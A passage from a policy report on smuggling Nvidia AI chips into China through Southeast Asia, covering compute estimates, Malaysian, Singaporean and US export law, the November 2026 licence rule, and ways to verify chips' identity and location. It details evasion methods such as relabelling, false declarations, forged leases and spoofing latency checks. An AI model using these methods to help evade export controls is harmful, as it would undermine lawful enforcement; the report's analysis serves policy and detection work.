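| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three ranges overlap, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI used CNAS's assumptions about sellers. All three also rely on much of the same press reporting.

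These totals include GPUs that went to China through Hong Kong or Japan, or in travellers' luggage. Applying the 95% share from Epoch AI's case list to them would mean that over 600,000 H100-equivalents went through Southeast Asia, but that share may be too high because small networks elsewhere are probably harder to detect. It is safer to say that the region accounts for most of the large known cases.

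### China's other sources of computing

ChinaTalk's estimate, published after the Supermicro indictment, covers every source of AI computing available to Chinese companies:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled GPUs | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Computing rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

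On these figures, smuggled GPUs make up about a sixth of the total and a quarter of the hardware inside China. With Epoch AI's higher estimate, they would be about a third of the hardware inside China.

The common unit hides some differences between chips. Most of the lawful imports by chip count were H20s, which are slow at raw arithmetic but have so much fast memory that ChinaTalk considers them arguably better than H100s for running finished AI models. The unit therefore understates lawful imports for that purpose. It may overstate the performance of Chinese chips, which outsiders have not tested thoroughly.

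Rented computing is the least certain source. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents and thinks the low end is more likely. The high end is roughly all the computing that cloud companies could have rented out to anyone.

Renting also involves the same companies as smuggling. The documents behind the HeadTopics story record $13.3 billion of Megaspeed contracts for restricted hardware, including deals with Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, but do not show any of the equipment entering China. Counting all of Megaspeed's GPUs as smuggled would count many of them twice, since some were in Malaysian data centres serving Chinese customers.

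Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that the United States approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. If all of them had been delivered, lawful imports would have exceeded Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025. But a Commerce Department official said in July that very few had shipped, and Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new policy.

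### Does smuggling pay?

Nvidia has long argued that large-scale smuggling makes little sense. It told the Financial Times that building data centres from smuggled products was a "losing proposition", technically and economically, because the company provides service and support only for authorised products. It also told The Information that claims of such smuggling were "far-fetched", according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. If Nvidia were right about the economics, the higher estimates would be hard to believe, because few companies would keep paying for equipment they could not use.

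The technical half of the argument has some merit. In a large cluster, thousands of GPUs work on one task, and a few faulty parts can hold up the rest. ChinaTalk doubts how much of the smuggled hardware works well in clusters of that size, but adds that outsiders don't know how easily engineers other than Nvidia's can repair its machines. A company running a finished AI model on a few separate servers needs Nvidia's help much less.

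Epoch AI estimates that sellers charge one and a half to two times the server maker's price. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than twice the $55 million that BIS spends on export enforcement in a year.

It is less clear whether buyers, who pay that premium, make money. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. This suggests that supply was plentiful, which is evidence against Nvidia's doubts about volume. But at such low rents, the owners of expensive smuggled servers may have earned poor returns, which would be consistent with Nvidia's economic argument.

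Still, Chinese companies have few good domestic substitutes for Nvidia chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 used Chinese chips for training. A company that cannot rent chips abroad because it cannot send its data there may buy smuggled ones despite the high price and lack of warranty.

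A Chinese firm offered the 72-GPU cabinet reported at a Shanghai data centre as security for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Jensen Huang once claimed that such cabinets, which can weigh more than 1,500 kg, were too big to smuggle. Grunewald cites other Chinese financing papers indicating that the AI company Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes those papers.

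Demand for smuggled chips seems to depend on which chips buyers can get legally. Interest in black-market chips appeared to fall when Washington lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, according to Epoch AI. Beijing then restricted H20 imports, and it is unclear whether the black market recovered.

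## Who has the legal power to stop a shipment in transit?

Each government can stop a shipment only on its own territory and under its own law. If a server is flown from Taiwan to China through Kuala Lumpur, Taiwan can stop it before departure, because its Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to send strategic high-tech goods to China. Malaysia has been able to stop it at the airport since July 2025, but only if the papers or an inspection reveal what it is. American law applies to the server throughout the journey, but American officers cannot seize it anywhere on this route.

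The powers of Malaysian customs depend on the declaration. If the papers show an AI server in transit to Shenzhen, an officer can ask for a permit and hold the server if there is none. If they show "computer components", the officer can act on the false description, but only after someone opens the carton. If they show an AI server for a data centre in Johor, the server can enter lawfully, because Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips. Malaysian officials then have no reason to stop the server until its owner tries to export it, which may be months later.

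### First a notice, then perhaps a permit

Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, announced the permit on 14 July 2025. According to MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), it applied immediately to all exports, transshipments and transits of these chips. Transshipped goods change to another aircraft or ship, while goods in transit leave on the one that brought them. A smuggler therefore can't avoid the permit requirement by declaring a stop in Kuala Lumpur as transit instead of transshipment, or the reverse.

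The legal basis is narrower than the announcement. MITI relied on Section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all control that requires permission for goods on no control list when their use or destination is suspect. Section 12 first requires anyone who knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that an unlisted item will serve a "restricted activity" to notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving it. In its guide to the Act, MITI defines restricted activities as those that support the development, production, handling or use of weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems.

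The notice and the permit are two stages of one procedure, which MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No 1/2025* and the law firm note Donovan & Ho's *MITI Directive on Export, Transshipment and Transit of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Chips* describe between them:

1. The exporter emails a form to MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before the goods move.
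2. The secretariat replies, saying whether the shipment needs a permit.
3. If it does, the exporter applies for one and attaches the manufacturer's classification of the product and a re-export licence from the country the chips came from.

The third step matters most for goods bound for China. MITI says that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. But an exporter sending American H100s from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen has to show MITI an American licence, and BIS reviews applications for that licence with a presumption of denial. Malaysia's permit requirement therefore blocks much the same shipments as the American rule, and Malaysia can still say it is applying its own law.

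It is less clear who has to start the procedure. MITI's announcement covers all exports of the chips, and in November 2026 the ministry repeated that anyone sending them out of Malaysia must first get a permit, Malaysiakini reported. But according to Donovan & Ho, the directive behind the announcement requires notice only from people who know or suspect that the chips will be used for a restricted activity. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia Introduces New Export Control Directive for Advanced AI Chips* links the directive to concern about smugglers using Malaysia to get around American controls, a different aim from preventing the spread of nuclear or chemical weapons.

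An honest exporter can avoid the difficulty by filing the form every time. But if a trader sent servers to a Chinese internet company, a defence lawyer could argue that the trader had no reason to think of weapons. Prosecutors could answer that GPUs can both simulate weapons and run chatbots, or that MITI had publicly told everyone to get a permit. Officials have announced no charges over the airport seizures that would test either argument.

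The legal weakness would disappear if Malaysia put AI chips on its Strategic Items List, because listed goods need a permit whatever the exporter suspects. MITI said in July 2025 that it was reviewing this step and described the catch-all as a way to close gaps in the meantime. MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), updated that December, still treated the chips as unlisted. It also addresses freight forwarders and other intermediaries, so a forwarder would struggle to claim that the rule concerned only its customer.

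### Seizing goods and punishing people

Malaysian officials can take the servers without a conviction. The *Strategic Trade Bill 2010*, which became the Act, provides for the forfeiture of listed and unlisted items when there is no prosecution, and it prevents owners from recovering costs or damages arising from a seizure. These powers suit transit cases because the sender and the buyer may both be abroad, and the only person within reach may be a forwarder who copied a description from an email.

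The penalties for people are harder to state because the largest published figures are for a different section of the Act. Malaysia (2017), a bill amending Section 9 on strategic items, set the maximum penalty for one class of offence at ten years in prison, a fine of RM10 million (about $2.4 million), or both. The maximum for a company was RM20 million. MITI controls AI chips under Section 12, so those figures do not automatically apply to AI chips. Donovan & Ho say only that violations can bring substantial fines and imprisonment, depending on how serious they are.

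Prosecutors have a simpler case under the Customs Act 1967, because giving customs false information is an offence whether or not the goods need a permit. They do not have to show that anyone had weapons in mind or that the servers were going to China. In the airport cases, the main evidence would be that a pallet declared as "computer components" held AI servers. The Act does not help if the papers are accurate, for example when a data centre imports servers under their real description and sells them a year later.

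### Singapore's choice of fraud

Singapore also has a law on strategic goods, the *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002*. The minister lists the military and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) that it covers, and a new American control number for a chip does not by itself change that list. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November 2026 that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use the country to get around them, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

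Prosecutors can charge such businesses with fraud. In the Aperia case, they allege that the buyers lied to Dell, Supermicro and Asus about who would use the servers. That charge does not depend on whether Singapore, the United States or any other country controlled the hardware. But fraud requires a victim. If a customer tells the seller the truth and the seller ships anyway, the seller has not been deceived, though the servers are just as likely to end up in China. If the New York case, in which prosecutors say a co-founder of the seller was part of the scheme, were tried in Singapore, the court would have to decide whether the company was deceived when one of its own directors knew.

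The other obvious charge is making a false customs declaration. That offence protects Singapore's own records, as the Customs Act protects Malaysia's. But the Singapore declaration may correctly list Malaysia as the servers' destination, in which case the false statement is made later, in another country.

### Thailand and Indonesia

Since 2019, Thailand's Trade Controls on Weapons of Mass Destruction Related Items Act has let the commerce ministry control dual-use goods, including goods in transit. Because the act is about weapons, Thai officials, like those in Malaysia, would have to connect a server for a Chinese cloud company to weapons before they could use the law with confidence.

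Indonesia has long had no single strategic trade law of this kind. Its officers rely mainly on general customs and trade law, so a false description gives them firmer grounds for seizure than the chip's American control number does. Neither Indonesia nor Thailand appears to have followed Malaysia in announcing a permit for AI chips, and most of the official reaction to the American rule of November 2026 came from Singapore and Malaysia. This leaves a gap in export controls in the two countries that appear most often as false destinations in the Supermicro and Keelung cases. A server that has lawfully reached Bangkok can probably leave again without any Thai official having to approve the sale.

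### American law abroad

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, which can include a server built in Taiwan around a chip made in Taiwan. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a controlled chip remains subject to the rule after someone builds it into a foreign board or server. A Taiwanese seller who sends such a server to Malaysia is therefore re-exporting it under American law and may need a licence from Washington as well as any Taiwanese permit.

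If the seller ignores this, the United States can prosecute people it can arrest, fine companies, and put foreign firms on the Entity List. It can also ask a manufacturer to stop shipping, as BIS did with Company-1 in August 2025. That request took effect without a court or foreign government because Supermicro is an American company with a lot to lose.

The agents who stopped Hao Global's baseboards in Atlanta and took the relabelled GPUs in New Jersey were on American soil. Servers that go from Taiwan to Malaysia never pass through an American port, and BIS has no power to open a carton in Penang. BIS needs the host country's cooperation even to check a buyer. According to CNAS, a Washington think tank, BIS has one export control officer covering all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

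BIS therefore relies on sellers to notice suspicious orders. In May 2025, when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it also issued guidance to help companies protect their supply chains against diversion. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that this guidance was coming. Its warning signs include a customer who never bought advanced chips before October 2022, a payment from a company that the end-user statement does not mention, and a data centre that cannot show it has the power and cooling to run the chips ordered.

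Sellers could have found all three warning signs in the documented cases. Hao Global made its first purchase in October 2024 after ten idle years, companies in Hong Kong and China paid for ALX's shipments to Singapore and Malaysia, and OBON reportedly lacked about 100 megawatts of power. But the guidance came after almost all those sales, and it forbids nothing by itself. It is mainly useful after a sale, because a seller who ignored a listed warning sign will have trouble persuading a court that it didn't know about the smuggling.

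The guidance also caused some confusion about which rules remained in force. A year later, BIS (2026) had to remind exporters that the older licence requirement for buyers headquartered in China had never lapsed. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) notes that this was true even for deliveries to Singapore or Malaysia.

### The licence rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department released a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026. BIS published it on 19 November, and it took effect that day. It is an interim final rule, meaning that companies must obey it while the agency collects comments, until 19 January 2027, and decides whether to change it. The published rule covers Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but not Norway or South Africa, which early press reports had also named.

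Exporters now need a licence to send controlled chips and servers to any of the five, to re-export them there from another country, or to transfer them between owners inside the country. BIS decides applications case by case, considering how well the country's export controls work and how closely it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Goods already in transit on the day of publication may still arrive without a licence if they do so within 30 days, by 19 December.

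No licence is necessary if the final recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. This covers the big cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The exporter must instead report each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report must list the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, and the product, its performance and the quantity.

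The exemption makes sense for Amazon, which has a great deal to lose by diverting servers and would be easy to prosecute. The court cases make it less reassuring, because Hao Global, Janford, ALX and Earthmade were all American companies. The reports would give BIS names and quantities to compare with other records, but only after the hardware has left.

A second part of the rule concerns Chinese companies renting computing power abroad, which had been lawful. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it gives, or will give, companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP, the American rules' measure of chip performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. Those would fill fewer than a hundred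 eight-GPU servers, a small installation for Johor.

Under this part, a data centre's owner must also get BIS's permission if, after delivery, it starts renting that much computing power to Chinese customers, and the original seller must have warned it of this. Holland & Knight adds that an exporter has to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as a shopping site's suggestions, are exempt.

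The rule on renting could raise the price that smugglers can charge. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies get more than twice as much computing power from chips rented abroad as from smuggled ones. If they lose much of that rented capacity, some may look for hardware inside China instead. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese AI companies were already trying to secure overseas capacity before the rule arrived.

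### Which cases the new rules would have reached

The table shows whether Malaysia's permit and the American licence for the five countries would have applied to each case, as prosecutors, officials and companies have described it. "Yes" means that somebody would have needed a permit or licence, not that the requirement would have stopped the shipment.

| Case | Malaysian permit | American licence |
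|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, order with a US end user | No, the boards went through Singapore | No, the seller saw a domestic sale |
| Hao Global, order with a Thai end user | Only if the boards went through Malaysia | Yes |
| GPUs relabelled in New Jersey | No, the papers named Canada | No, for the same reason |
| Company-1 | No, the buyer was reportedly in Thailand | Yes, from the first order |
| ALX | Yes, for GPUs leaving Malaysia | Yes, but not for customers declared in Japan |
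| Lui | Yes, for servers leaving Malaysia | Yes |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | No | Yes |
| Keelung | No | Yes, for the 50 servers sent through Indonesia |
| Aperia | Yes, if the servers left Malaysia | Yes, in both Singapore and Malaysia |
| Kuala Lumpur seizures | Yes, and it was in force | Depends on the real route and buyer |
| Gigabyte's cabinet | Yes, and it was in force | Yes |

An American licence requirement would have made the most difference in the case of Company-1. Supermicro's staff had doubts about this customer in 2024 but dropped them, allegedly under pressure from colleagues who wanted the sales. The same papers would also have gone to officials who had no financial stake in the order and could compare it with other companies' applications. An official with a list of Thai data centres might have asked where a little-known Bangkok firm would find 100 megawatts.

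A license review might still have failed, because Company-1 allegedly had false leases ready and BIS would have received them too. A licensing officer is no better than a salesperson at spotting a forged lease and has to decide many more cases. The advantage of a license review is that it happens while the servers are still in the warehouse. In the actual case, BIS asked for a hold only after many of the servers had allegedly left for China.

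The new licence does not address false declarations that avoid the five countries. The export filings linked to the New Jersey relabelling described adapters bound for Canada, and Hao Global's first boards were supposed to stay in the United States. Eight of the Keelung servers went through Japan and Hong Kong. Smugglers have already changed routes when one closed, so some of this trade will probably move to countries not on the list. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, presumably for this reason.

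Malaysia's permit covers the second flight, where the American licence applies legally but has little practical effect. If the permit rule had existed earlier, the people moving Lui's 27 servers out of Kuala Lumpur would have been breaking Malaysian law, and one of them would probably not have emailed a Malaysian official about it. But the rule stops only people who apply for a permit or are caught without one. Gigabyte's cabinet reached Malaysia after the rule began, and if it then went on to Shanghai, as its serial numbers suggest, nobody at the Malaysian border stopped it.

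### Sovereignty and cost

The governments on the route object to enforcing American controls. Malaysia says it supports multilateral commitments, such as the treaties against weapons of mass destruction. The United States sets its chip controls alone, has changed them repeatedly since 2022, and now licenses some H200 sales to China itself. A Malaysian customs officer could reasonably ask why a server is contraband in Kuala Lumpur when Washington might approve the same server for direct shipment to Tencent.

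Both governments have nonetheless moved closer to the American position. Wong offered to help American officials check companies in Singapore and said his government knows how data centres there use their chips. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply with the new restrictions. Before the rule came out, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States but would collaborate.

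They have practical reasons to cooperate. BIS will consider each country's enforcement when it decides on licences, so if a government lets chips leak, its own data centres may wait longer for theirs. Under the rule, the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider measures against them, including import restrictions, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. For exporters like Malaysia and Thailand, such restrictions could cost far more than the chip trade is worth.

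Malaysia also has much investment at stake. Data centres accounted for RM95.8 billion, or 43.9%, of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026, up from RM1.25 billion in 2021, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves Chinese customers. Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users, though Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services.

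In the days before the rule appeared, bankers told the newspaper that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled. They expected delays of up to six months while lenders waited for Washington. "If the GPUs can't come in, you can't even offer any compute," one banker said. YTL Power lost about RM5.5 billion of its market value within the week. Analysts suspected that its data centre business depended on Megaspeed.

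These figures show how much the sector depends on American chips, but they do not measure the cost of the licence requirement. The bankers spoke anonymously, before anyone had seen the text of the rule, and while the Megaspeed scandal was frightening investors. One of them said that no one would lend to a company under American investigation, which would be true even without a new rule. Half the sector's capacity also served Chinese customers, so any tightening of American policy could hurt it, and the limit on rented computing probably threatens its income more than the hardware licence does.

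American supporters of the rule see the same boom as a reason for it. For more than two years, companies in these countries could buy advanced chips without a licence, and HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* says this gap allowed the growth of data centres whose computing power Chinese firms could rent. Commerce officials had been criticised for not acting on Megaspeed. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said the rule showed that America was serious about closing loopholes that China had exploited for years, according to HeadTopics' *US tightens AI chip export rules*. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is unusual for one that BIS has to administer.

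The case for checking before shipment gets its best support from the Zheng order, which failed because two companies asked questions first.

Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, The Tech Portal reported. American technology companies made a similar argument against the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains their reasoning that buyers in friendly countries who had to wait for a licence might turn to other suppliers, which would use the income to catch up. Other AI companies supported the 2025 rule, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

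That objection carries less weight against the new rule, which covers five countries and doesn't limit how much they can buy. The old rule covered most of the world and capped many countries' purchases. Buyers in the five countries have few good alternatives for now, since Huawei cannot make enough chips even for China. But much depends on how long BIS takes to decide. An honest start-up in Johor that waits eight months for a licence may lose its building, its loan and its customers, while Amazon can fill the same building without waiting.

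Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told The Straits Times that tougher controls could also be an opportunity if Malaysia gave MITI more powers and attracted domestic customers to replace Chinese ones. The government is starting with disclosure requirements, and Johari said in November that data centres would have to report their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysia would then know for the first time roughly how many GPUs should be running in the country, and could ask why any were not.

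## Which checks can see past a changed label?

Checks can detect a changed label by reading the hardware itself or by comparing the shipper's papers with records the shipper does not hold. Most of these checks cost little compared with a $280,000 server, but the most reliable ones require the server to be plugged in, which rarely happens before it reaches its final owner.

### Five identifiers, from weakest to strongest

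The table starts with the identifier that is easiest to falsify. The last three columns give a judgement, based on published accounts, of whether each check would have exposed the deception.

| Identifier | Check | Cost | SANDKYAN boards | Kuala Lumpur servers | Replica servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carton label | Looking at the pallet | Almost none | No | Only if the maker's marks were still on the cartons | No |
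| Sticker on the case or board | Opening the carton | An officer's time, and repacking | Only through signs of tampering | Yes | Only through signs of tampering |
| Papers | Comparing them with the records of sellers, banks and carriers | Staff time, and often help from abroad | Yes | Yes, if the seller's invoice named the servers | Yes, if someone had called the landlord about the leases |
| Serial number in the electronics | Starting the machine and reading the number | A technician, suitable power and, for a bare board, a matching server | Yes | Yes | Yes, because a replica does not start |
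| Cryptographic identity | Having the running chip sign a message | The same, plus a network connection | Yes for the H200s, no for the A100s | Yes, if the chips were recent | Yes |

Documents are a better check than stickers, even though anyone can type a false invoice, because other companies keep their own records of the same shipment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates document checks as low in effectiveness because buyers can forge papers and hide who owns their companies. That rating is fair for checks made before a sale, but bank and shipping records became some of the best evidence against Hao Global and ALX after the goods had moved.

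A serial number in the electronics is harder to change than a sticker, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that it may also be forgeable. They would use serial numbers to screen equipment and a cryptographic check to confirm what it is.

The cryptographic check uses a secret key inside each recent Nvidia data-centre GPU. The chip signs messages with the key, and a verifier can test the signature against a certificate without learning the key. Engineers call this attestation. NVIDIA describes how its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, does it:

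1. A program on the server collects measurements of the GPU's firmware (its built-in software) and settings.
2. The GPU signs the measurements with its own key.
3. The program sends the signed measurements to an Nvidia service.
4. The service compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built that firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

Copying a genuine server's serial number onto a replica does not copy the key. A SANDKYAN sticker doesn't affect the result either, because the program does not read the outside of the board.

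The software offers attestation only on the Blackwell generation and the newer Vera Rubin. It can monitor H100s and H200s, which make up much of the hardware in the court cases, but cannot verify their signatures. It does not support A100s at all. An inspector could still test an H100 with other software, since the chip has the functions needed for attestation and Avellar and Grunewald report a working prototype of a location check on it.

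### At the border

Opening the cartons revealed the servers at Kuala Lumpur, and it is still the best check a customs officer has. It works because a complete AI server is hard to mistake for a box of cables. A bare baseboard is harder to recognise, because the officer has to know that eight large heat sinks on one board usually mean data-centre GPUs, whatever is printed on the label. The undercover agent in New Jersey knew this, and most officers could learn it from a sheet of photographs that would cost almost nothing.

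Weighing costs nothing extra, because carriers do it anyway, but "components" and "adapters" have no expected weight to compare.

The published accounts of the seizures do not mention X-ray scanning, which deserves more attention. Airport security staff already scan a great deal of air cargo for explosives, so the extra cost is training. Relabelling a carton hardly changes its X-ray image, because paper and ink barely show up, and a trained operator could probably pick out the heat sinks of an eight-GPU board. But dense metal can hide detail on a full pallet, and no scan can distinguish an H100 from an H200 or show whether the shipment has a permit. Scanning is therefore mostly useful for choosing which cartons to open.

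Starting a server lets a technician identify every GPU by model and serial number within minutes. This is awkward in a cargo shed because the server needs a lot of power, a bare baseboard does not run outside a matching server, and the owner of lawful goods will complain about any damage. The check suits goods that officers have already seized, or laboratories such as those that must test samples of licensed H200s in the United States.

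### At the buyer's site

A seller that has kept its sales records can easily match serial numbers to them. Gigabyte traced the cabinet in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer within three days of Bloomberg's report. The check fails when the buyer prints the right numbers, as Company-1 allegedly did.

Avellar and Grunewald concluded from that indictment that inspectors should test whether the equipment works, check the stickers for tampering, and compare the people who show them around with a list of names the company submitted beforehand. That comparison would have made it harder for Willy Sun to pose as a law firm's assistant.

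BIS's records are a poor guide to what inspectors should find at a site. Licence applications and export filings give the quantities shipped over time, not what a site holds today, and the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. BIS does require logs and twice-yearly reports from a small group of pre-approved data centres, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending that requirement to others.

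Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but expensive and intrusive, and video inspection as a medium option. These ratings are their judgements, not trial results. Sun allegedly chose the pictures that an auditor saw in August 2025. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the auditor instead direct the camera live, pick racks at random and ask staff to open a server or hold up a code. AI-generated video would still be a threat, so they would also use cameras that sign their own footage.

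BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to courier those GPUs to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Someone whose servers were in China would struggle to meet the deadline. The sample can be small. If a tenth of a buyer's GPUs are missing and BIS asks for 22, the chance of picking at least one missing GPU is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. If half are missing, five requests give a 97% chance. These odds are nearly the same for a buyer with 2,000 GPUs as for one with 20,000.

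Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden on honest owners would be very small, because data centres already remove faulty GPUs. They cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. Embassies would have more to do, because they would need secure storage and staff who could spot a replica or a swapped identifier. In practice, those staff would have to switch the returned chip on.

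**Power supply** is the only one of these checks that works without a list of serial numbers. An inspector who knows roughly how many servers a company bought can check whether the building could run them. If it lacks the transformers and cooling to do so, as the buyer's site in the Keelung case reportedly did, the servers cannot all be running there. The check takes one visit or a call to the electricity company, but it cannot catch a buyer with a real data centre who diverts part of each order.

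A refused inspection can also be informative. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports that Nvidia suspended shipments to Megaspeed after Nvidia staff could not open certain boxes during a visit. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on the no-sale list. Huang told senators on 3 December that Nvidia had still not found proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. He conceded that others had smuggled them, "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

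### Measuring distance by delay

Unlike the checks described so far, location verification by signal delay does not require anyone to visit or move the hardware. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, the chip sends back a signed reply, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km in a millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 km of distance:

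maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200,000 km per second

If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur and the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km. A reply from Beijing, about 4,350 km away, would take at least 43 milliseconds. Even Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is almost 1,900 km away, so any reply in under 18 milliseconds rules out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland. Real cables bend and chips take time to compute a signature, but these delays only increase the calculated maximum distance.

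A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. If the reply takes 60 milliseconds, the chip could be in Beijing, or in Kuala Lumpur behind a bad connection. An operator can always add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. Even over a radio or satellite link, where signals travel at about 300,000 km a second, the round trip to Beijing would take 29 milliseconds.

Avellar and Grunewald nonetheless list fast private links as a way to disguise a chip's position. These links can mislead systems that convert delay into distance using typical internet speeds, which give a tighter estimate but can be wrong. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies this conversion as one of the main technical problems. A verifier who uses the physical limit on signal speed avoids it, but gets a wider circle of possible locations and needs more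 landmarks.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that few experts favour satellite positioning because the signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to forge. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, one specialist describes an alternative in which systems regularly confirm each other's presence, so that nobody could move one without moving the whole group. This doesn't show where the systems are, and it would miss a smuggler who took the whole group.

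Delay measurement needs a chip with power, a network connection and firmware the verifier can trust, as well as a register of where each chip should be. It would have found nothing in the New Jersey warehouse or the free zone at Kuala Lumpur, because a GPU in a carton cannot reply. The first useful signal comes after delivery, when a chip replies from the wrong place or, more probably, does not reply.

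Servers can also be silent for innocent reasons, such as storage, repair or a customer keeping its network off the internet for security. Company-1 could have explained why more than 2,000 boxed servers were silent, but doing so month after month would have been harder, and an official could then have asked it to plug one in.

### What the tests have shown

Two papers from 2026 tested parts of the method on real GPUs. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, rented GPUs from cloud providers and tried to confirm the GPUs' locations without help from Nvidia or the providers. For a B200, they used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices whose positions are public. In this test, 169 of the devices measured how long the machine that held the GPU took to reply.

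The nearest landmark device had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which by the formula puts the machine within 79 km of it. Combining the measurements placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named, and the test ruled out all 11 decoy locations. The test placed an older V100 within 270 km of its stated site, because the nearest landmark was farther away. One of the 169 landmarks had to be excluded because it reported a time that was physically impossible for its registered position, so a working system would have to check its landmarks too.

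An earlier attempt shows how much landmarks matter. Alpay and Alpay timed connections from a machine in Sofia to 30 public servers, and the smallest single circle had a radius of 3,168 km. That ruled out New York, Singapore and seven other cities, but not Reykjavik. A circle of that size around Kuala Lumpur would include much of southern China.

Both results come from machines whose operators had no reason to cheat. The devices also timed the host's network connection, not the GPU, so somebody could leave an ordinary computer at the approved address to respond in place of a GPU that had been moved elsewhere.

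Attestation is meant to prevent that, since only the right chip has the key. But Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its key storage to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip in a laboratory. A smuggler's customer has that kind of access. Tee and Happel propose using tiny manufacturing differences between chips instead.

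Tee and Happel's test program makes parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. They ran it on 24 rented H200s, ten times for each of two starting values, for 480 runs in total. They stored eight of every ten runs as a reference and tried to match the other two. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two runs identified it every time.

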